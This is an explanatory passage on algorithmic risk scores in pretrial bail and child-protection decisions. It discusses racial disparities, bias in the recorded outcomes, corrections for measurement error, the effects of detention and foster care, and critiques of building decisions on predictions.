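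The Michigan disparity was concentrated among children whom the agency would investigate again if they stayed at home. Among these children, 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of white children entered care. The gap among other children was about half a percentage point. Because earlier research in Michigan found that placement improved children's later safety, schooling and criminal records, Baron and colleagues suggest that the agency may be leaving too many high-risk white children at home. White investigators placed high-risk Black children more often than high-risk white children, and Black investigators did the reverse.

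*Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) reports bounds from national data that also show higher placement rates for Black children at equal potential for maltreatment. The Colorado hotline trial included too few Black children to show whether a score narrows such gaps.

Errors in recording race can make disparities look smaller. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) compared the race investigators recorded with the race people reported for themselves. They found that investigators misclassified 8–9% of Black and white children, which concealed about 24% of the disparity in placement.

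### If the outcome is itself biased

All these comparisons treat two people as equally risky if the same event would appear in both their records. Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups would commit an offence if released, but police would arrest 20 of the 30 in the first group and 10 of the 30 in the second. The measured baseline risk is 20% for the first group and 10% for the second, although their behaviour is the same. If judges released the first group less often, an analyst would attribute some of that gap to risk and understate the disparity.

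Arnold and colleagues note that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could raise measured misconduct. They add that finding no gap at equal Y(0) would not rule out discrimination elsewhere in the system. Baron and colleagues cite evidence that medical staff may report Black children more readily in equally severe cases, which would make their estimates of disparity too low.

Bias in the outcome measure also weakens the suggestion that Michigan leaves too many white children at home. A new investigation opens only if someone makes a report and a screener decides to investigate, and the study finds that screeners do so more readily for Black children. Some Black children counted as high-risk may therefore be in less danger than the white children counted as high-risk. If so, part of the difference in placement could come from removing Black children unnecessarily.

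## Whether risk without intervention is the right thing to predict

Even a perfect estimate of baseline risk could mislead an official. It might predict the wrong event, since the records contain arrests and phone calls instead of crimes and injuries. It might also identify people whom the available intervention wouldn't help.

### What the recorded events stand for

| Recorded event | What officials want to prevent | Why the two differ |
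|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | Flight | Many people forget a date and come back later |
| New arrest | New crime | Police miss many crimes and arrest some innocent people |
| Re-referral | Abuse or neglect | Callers miss some harm and report some safe families |
| Placement in foster care | Severe harm | Investigators and courts choose which children to remove |

Far more people miss court dates than flee. *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021), a review of research on bail, reports that 17% of people charged with felonies and released in the 75 largest US counties in 2009 missed a court date, but only 3% had still not returned after a year. It also cites evidence that cheap text-message reminders greatly reduce missed dates, which suggests that many people didn't know when to appear. A score trained on missed dates treats someone who forgot a hearing the same as someone who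 fled the state.

Placement has a different problem, because the agency that uses the score also helps produce the outcome. Suppose that 20 of every 100 children are in severe danger in each of two types of family. Investigators remove 15 of the 20 from the first type but 5 from the second, whose parents can usually afford a lawyer. A model trained on placements would put the risk at 15% for the first type and 5% for the second, and tests against past placements would not reveal the error.

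Allegheny County's hotline staff don't decide on foster care placement, but their colleagues strongly influence it. Gross and Baron (2021), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, describe the 22-question form that Michigan investigators use to decide whether a child needs foster care. Some questions call for judgment, such as whether a parent can put the child's needs first. Gross and Baron cite research showing that investigators often adjust their answers until the form gives the result they expected.

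*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines a similar form from Washington State that more than 30 states have adopted. In 31.5% of cases where workers' written notes described an unsafe home, workers had marked "no risk" for that item on the form. The same workers wrote both, so the mismatch doesn't show which was right. Parents' cooperation with the agency was among the strongest predictors of the form's overall risk rating. Cooperation may depend on how a parent and a worker get along, so a model trained on such ratings could learn to treat a difficult relationship between them as a danger to the child.

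Hospital records offer a check that doesn't depend on the agency's own decisions. Researchers compared Allegheny County's placement-risk scores with records from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh for 47,305 children reported between April 2010 and May 2016. The county was not yet using the AFST, so the scores could not have influenced how workers treated these children.

| Children with a hospital visit, per 100 | Highest-scoring 5% | Lowest-scoring 50% |
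|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The scores had no relation to hospital visits for cancer. If high scores merely identified families who used this hospital more, those visits should have risen with the scores too. The comparison is good evidence that a score trained on placement also predicts physical danger. It is weaker evidence about baseline risk, because the injuries happened under the decisions the county made. It also compares the two ends of the scale, so it doesn't show whether a child who scores 15 is in more danger than one who scores 10.

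### Correcting for errors in the outcome

An intervention can change how often people notice harm as well as how often harm occurs. Suppose 40 of 100 children will come to harm if the county doesn't investigate. Callers report 60% of the harmed children and 10% of the others, which makes 24 + 6 = 30 re-referrals. If the county investigates, only 20 children come to harm. But the families see more professionals, who report 80% of the harmed children and 20% of the others, for a total of 16 + 16 = 32 re-referrals. Anyone judging by re-referrals would conclude that investigation made things slightly worse, even though it halved the harm.

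Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, developed a correction for this problem. Let h be the true rate of harm under the baseline decision, α the share of unharmed people whom the records wrongly show as harmed, and β the share of harmed people whom the records miss. Then

P(Y(0)=1) = (1 − β) · h + α · (1 − h)

and so

h = (P(Y(0)=1) − α) / (1 − α − β)

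For the children whom the county doesn't investigate, this gives (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.50 = 40%, the correct rate. The method applies the same correction when fitting the model. It also reweights the cases that received the baseline decision so that they represent everyone.

To find α and β, an analyst needs two facts from outside the records, such as that one type of case has no risk and that another is certain to end badly. The recorded rate equals α for the first type and 1 − β for the second. Knowing the true average risk can replace either fact. Such facts are easier to find in medicine, where a biopsy can settle a diagnosis, than in child protection, where no type of reported family is sure to be safe.

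Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 simulated cases. The table shows how often each model predicted the true outcome under the baseline decision, for two patterns of error in the records.

| What the model corrects for | Records miss 40% of bad outcomes | Records are wrong 20% of the time in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 55% |
| Recording errors only | 62% | 60% |
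| Past decisions only | 51% | 75% |
| Both, with known error rates | 74% | 73% |
| Both, with estimated error rates | 69% | 67% |

Correcting only for past decisions worked well when the two kinds of recording error were equally common, because such errors don't change whether a case is more likely than not to end badly, though they would still distort the probabilities. In the second column, the full correction with estimated error rates was less accurate than ignoring recording errors, even though the simulation satisfied the method's assumptions.

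In a related example from a healthcare programme for high-risk patients, an algorithm used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. Guerdan and colleagues calculate that cost wrongly indicated high need for 37% of low-need patients outside the programme and 64% of those inside it. Closer medical supervision in the programme would explain the difference, since it raises costs even for patients who don't need much care.

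The basic method assumes that the error rates α and β are the same for everyone who received the same decision. That would be wrong if police patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Guerdan and colleagues say their method can be combined with others that let error rates vary, but the analyst would then need outside information about each group. Nobody seems to have enough of this information to apply the correction to bail or hotline records with confidence.

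### Goals that the score leaves out

An official may also have good reasons for a decision that are unrelated to the predicted event. Suppose a judge counts a missed court date as 100 units of harm. Maria, an invented defendant, has a 30% risk of missing court and cares for two small children, so the judge puts the harm of jailing her at 40 units. Paul has a 20% risk and no dependants, and jailing him would do 15 units of harm. Jailing Maria would prevent an expected 30 units of harm but cause 40, while jailing Paul would prevent an expected 20 and cause 15. The judge therefore releases Maria and jails Paul, even though his risk is lower.

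An analyst who looked only at missed court dates would call this a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues call the analyst's error omitted-payoff bias, because the analyst has left out some of the harms and benefits that the judge weighed. A comparison that holds the number of people in jail constant, as some of the New York simulations did, can have this bias because it treats jail as equally harmful to everyone.

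According to Dobbie and Yang, the law requires judges to weigh the defendant's liberty as well as the risks of release. Measuring more outcomes, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, reduces the bias, but no list of outcomes can rule out that a judge cared about something else. An analyst who is free to invent goals can also make almost any decision look reasonable. The argument that a judge had other goals is most convincing when the judge can name the goal and the law permits it.

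### What jail and cash bail do to defendants

Jail has large effects that a pretrial risk score doesn't measure. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018; summarised in Dobbie and Yang) compared more than 400,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami whose cases went to lenient or strict bail judges.

| Outcome | Effect of detention, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Missed court date | −15.6 |
| New arrest before the case ends | −18.9 |
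| New arrest after the case ends | +12.1 |
| Conviction | +14.0 |
| Formal employment three to four years later | −9.4 |

Convictions rose mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Someone in jail has a weaker bargaining position and can sometimes go home at once by pleading guilty in exchange for a sentence of time already served. The researchers suggest that a conviction makes it harder to find work, which may lead to more crime. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention had no net effect on future crime once they counted arrests both before and after the case ended.

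A score that predicts new arrests before trial covers only the period when jail would prevent them. If a defendant has a 30% risk of being arrested before trial if released, the judge knows roughly how much jail would reduce that risk, but not how much it would increase the risk of arrest later.

The researchers estimate that detaining a typical defendant in their comparison has a net cost to society of between $55,143 and $99,124. This includes jail, later crime, lost earnings and the cost of finding people who miss court, but not the loss of freedom or any deterrent effect the threat of jail has on other people. The estimate applies only to defendants whom some judges would jail and others would release. They made up about 13% of the sample and more often faced minor or nonviolent charges.

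Cash bail seems to have much less effect on behaviour. *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (Ouss and Stevenson, 2022) examines a reform by Philadelphia prosecutors that sharply reduced the use of low cash bail and pretrial supervision without changing how many people stayed in jail. It found no evidence that having money at stake reduced missed court dates or crime. A study by Gupta and others, cited by Dobbie and Yang, found that assigning cash bail hardly affected missed court dates but raised new crime by 0.7 percentage points a year. Cash bail may therefore lead some defendants to commit the crimes that judges hoped to prevent.

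A court can compare such effects directly. Albright (2025) studied a programme that reduced the use of money bail and sped up releases. It cut detention by 26 days for each additional missed court appearance. Someone who thinks that preventing one missed appearance isn't worth 26 days in jail should favour the programme, whatever the defendants' baseline risk.

### What foster care does to children

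Estimates disagree on whether foster care helps. *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) compared Illinois children whose families were assigned in rotation to investigators with different placement rates. According to Gross and Baron, foster care reduced later earnings and increased crime among children whose placement investigators might disagree about. *Child Protection and Adult Crime* (Doyle, 2007) found that school-aged children on the margin of placement had fewer adult arrests if they stayed at home. Doyle (2011) reported that placement made delinquency and emergency healthcare more likely.

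Gross and Baron used the same design on more than 200,000 investigations of school-aged children in Michigan between 2008 and 2016 and found the opposite. Placement cut the share of children with a later allegation of abuse or neglect by 13.2 percentage points, from a base of 25.5%. It also raised school attendance by 6% and maths scores by 0.36 standard deviations. Baron and Gross (2022) later found, in *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?*, that placement substantially reduced adult arrests and convictions.

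The most likely explanation is that foster care differed between the two states. Foster children in Illinois stayed in care longer than those in any other state and moved between foster homes more often than those in all but two. Michigan children spent an average of 19 months in care, and the benefits appeared only three to five years after placement, when most had returned to their parents. In the meantime, their parents had received help such as drug treatment and parenting classes. Gross and Baron think the parents' improvement was the main reason their children did better.

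Doyle advises caution about the Illinois estimates because some are very large. Even so, two children with the same baseline risk could have fared quite differently depending on which state removed them. A baseline risk score wouldn't show this difference, and neither would the AFST's prediction of placement, which doesn't cover what happens to children afterwards.

### Four types of defendant

Imai and colleagues propose replacing the risk score with a triage score, which accounts for what would happen under both decisions. They add a fourth type of defendant, "backlash", to the three in their earlier Dane County analysis, and rename the "risky" type "hopeless". The last two columns of the table show two possible mixes of 100 defendants.

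| Type | If released | If given cash bail | First mix | Second mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest | 60 | 35 |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest | 15 | 40 |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest | 0 | 25 |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest | 25 | 0 |

In both mixes, 40 people would have a new arrest if the judge released everyone, and 25 would if the judge set cash bail for everyone. Even an experiment that assigned cash bail by lottery could reveal only these two totals, not which mix was correct, because no defendant experiences both decisions.

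A triage score would give the probability that a defendant belongs to each type. Imai and colleagues have not built one, but they show how to compare decisions without knowing what share of defendants belongs to each type, provided that the loss assigned to each decision is additive. Loss is additive if a court assigns one loss to what happens under the decision it makes and another to what would have happened under the alternative, with no extra loss for a particular combination of the two.

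Suppose a new arrest costs 1 unit and a cash bail order costs 0.1. Releasing all 100 people costs 40 units, and giving them all cash bail costs 10 + 25 = 35, whichever mix is correct. If the court also added a penalty for each arrest that cash bail causes, it would apply to nobody in the first mix and to 25 people in the second, so nobody could calculate the total without knowing which mix is correct. Imai and colleagues explain that, under unconfoundedness, expected costs can be estimated only if they are additive.

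Adding the outcome under cash bail can change the best decision for people with the same baseline risk.

| Out of 100 defendants | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| New arrests if released | 40 | 40 |
| New arrests if given cash bail | 25 | 38 |
| Cost of release | 40 | 40 |
| Cost of cash bail | 35 | 48 |
| Cost of cash bail, ignoring arrests that follow it | 10 | 10 |

A court that looked only at baseline risk would give cash bail to both groups, but if it also counted arrests after cash bail, it would release the second group.

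The researchers also allow for regret, a cost for having missed a better alternative. Let c be the cost of a cash bail order, k the cost of an arrest after cash bail, and r the regret over ordering cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. An arrest after release costs 1. The expected costs are then

Cash bail: c + k · P(Y(1)=1) + r · P(Y(0)=0)

Release: P(Y(0)=1) + r · k · P(Y(1)=0)

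The last term is regret over releasing someone who would have had no new arrest under cash bail. Because losses must be additive, the term also applies to safe defendants. This is odd, since a judge has no reason to regret a release that did no harm.

As Imai and colleagues acknowledge, regret adds no new kind of preference when there are only two decisions and two outcomes. If c is 0.1, k is 1 and r is 0.5, the formulas always lead to the same decision as a simpler rule without regret that assigns a loss of 1.5 to each arrest and 0.1 to each cash bail order. Regret makes a difference when judges have more options, such as low bail, high bail and detention without bail.

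### Weighing the costs in Utah

Whether showing judges the PSA was worthwhile in the Utah trial depends on how bad a cash bail order is compared with a new arrest. In the raw figures, judges who saw the score ordered cash bail about 53 fewer times per 1,000 defendants, and about eight more people per 1,000 had a new arrest after release. About 141 per 1,000 in each group had a new arrest after cash bail. When regret isn't counted, showing the score was therefore worthwhile if one cash bail order is at least 15% as bad as a new arrest. This threshold is rough, because the difference in total arrests could easily be due to chance.

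Imai and colleagues repeated the comparison for many combinations of penalties, adjusting for the facts in the judges' files. The higher the penalty assigned to cash bail, the more often decisions made with the PSA did better, as expected when the score leads judges to release more people. Giving more weight to arrests after cash bail usually favoured the PSA too, but had the opposite effect for violent arrests when regret was zero. A little regret also favoured the PSA, but further increases added less because they also raised the penalty for release.

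They also searched for the best simple rule, a decision tree at most two questions deep. With missed court dates as the outcome and a small amount of regret, counting missed dates after cash bail led to a rule that ordered substantially less cash bail. With the same penalty for imposing cash bail, a court that used only baseline risk would have chosen a harsher rule.

The search for the best rule requires unconfoundedness, but the comparison between judges with and without the PSA doesn't. The researchers chose the weights for each kind of error themselves, and they say officials should supply their own before anyone uses the method. That could be difficult, since judges would have to state openly how many unneeded cash bail orders they would accept to prevent one arrest.

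### Reasons to keep predicting baseline risk

Baseline risk limits how much good an intervention can do. If 5 of 100 defendants would be arrested again after release, no form of bail can prevent more than five of them from being arrested. A low baseline risk can therefore be enough to justify leaving someone alone, even if nobody knows the effect of intervening. But high risk alone doesn't justify intervening, because the intervention may not help the defendant avoid a new arrest, or may even make one more likely.

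Risk without intervention is also easier to estimate than the effect of intervening. The analyst needs outcomes under only one decision, and has to address unrecorded information and overlap only for that decision. Estimating the effect requires doing this for both decisions, and errors in the two estimates can add up. Even if the effect is the right quantity to predict, a noisy estimate of it may guide decisions worse than a good estimate of baseline risk, particularly where the effect tends to rise with the risk.

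Legal decisions sometimes depend directly on baseline risk. Dobbie and Yang describe the federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 as favouring bail unless release would fail to ensure that the defendant appears or would endanger others, which is a question about Y(0). But they also cite a 1951 Supreme Court ruling that bail may be no higher than is reasonably likely to bring the defendant to trial. To apply that rule, a judge has to know how the defendant would respond to different amounts, and baseline risk doesn't measure that.

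Choosing people by the effect of intervention can also seem unfair. Suppose cash bail would cut one defendant's risk of a new arrest from 15% to zero and another's from 40% to 30%. A judge who wanted to prevent the most arrests would impose it on the first, who is much less dangerous. At a hotline, the same approach would favour families who respond well to help over families who have resisted it before, even if their child is in greater danger. An agency with a duty to protect that child can't close the call just because earlier visits failed, though it may need to try something different.

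### Objections to starting from a prediction

Some critics think it is a mistake to search for a better prediction target. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu and colleagues argue that agencies should treat a new score as a change in policy and judge it by what happens to people. A score takes money and staff time that the agency could spend on something else, such as more services. The paper cites Wang and colleagues, who go further and question whether institutions can legitimately base consequential decisions on predictions about individuals.

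Liu and colleagues cite evidence from education that prediction alone may achieve little. An observational study found that Wisconsin's system for identifying likely school dropouts had weak or no effects on students. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial of an advising programme that used student data found a 7-point rise in graduation rates. The two cases differ in many ways, but the university's programme included help for students as well as information about them.

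A court that focuses on predicting who will miss a hearing may overlook ways to help people attend. Suppose that text message reminders would reduce the number of people who miss court among 100 released defendants from 22 to 15. The reminders would prevent seven missed dates without jailing anyone, and jailing all 100 defendants would then prevent only 15 more. Baseline risk depends on what the court offers along with release, so treating it as a fixed trait of the defendant makes jail look more useful than it would be if the court sent reminders.

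Liu and colleagues also warn that scores can lend legitimacy to budget cuts. If a county has enough investigators for only 30 of every 100 calls, a score may help it choose the 30, but it may also make the shortage look like a technical problem that the county has solved. But the county still has to choose today which calls to investigate, and workers without a score also make predictions, which nobody writes down or tests.

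Replacing risk with estimated benefit does not ensure that a tool will work either. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which caseworkers received recommendations, based on estimated effects, about which employment programme would help each jobseeker most. These critics would prefer such recommendations, but the caseworkers largely ignored them. In the Colorado hotline trial, by contrast, children's outcomes, as measured in hospital records, improved when teams saw a score that did not estimate benefit. The teams may have combined the score with their own sense of which families an investigation would help.
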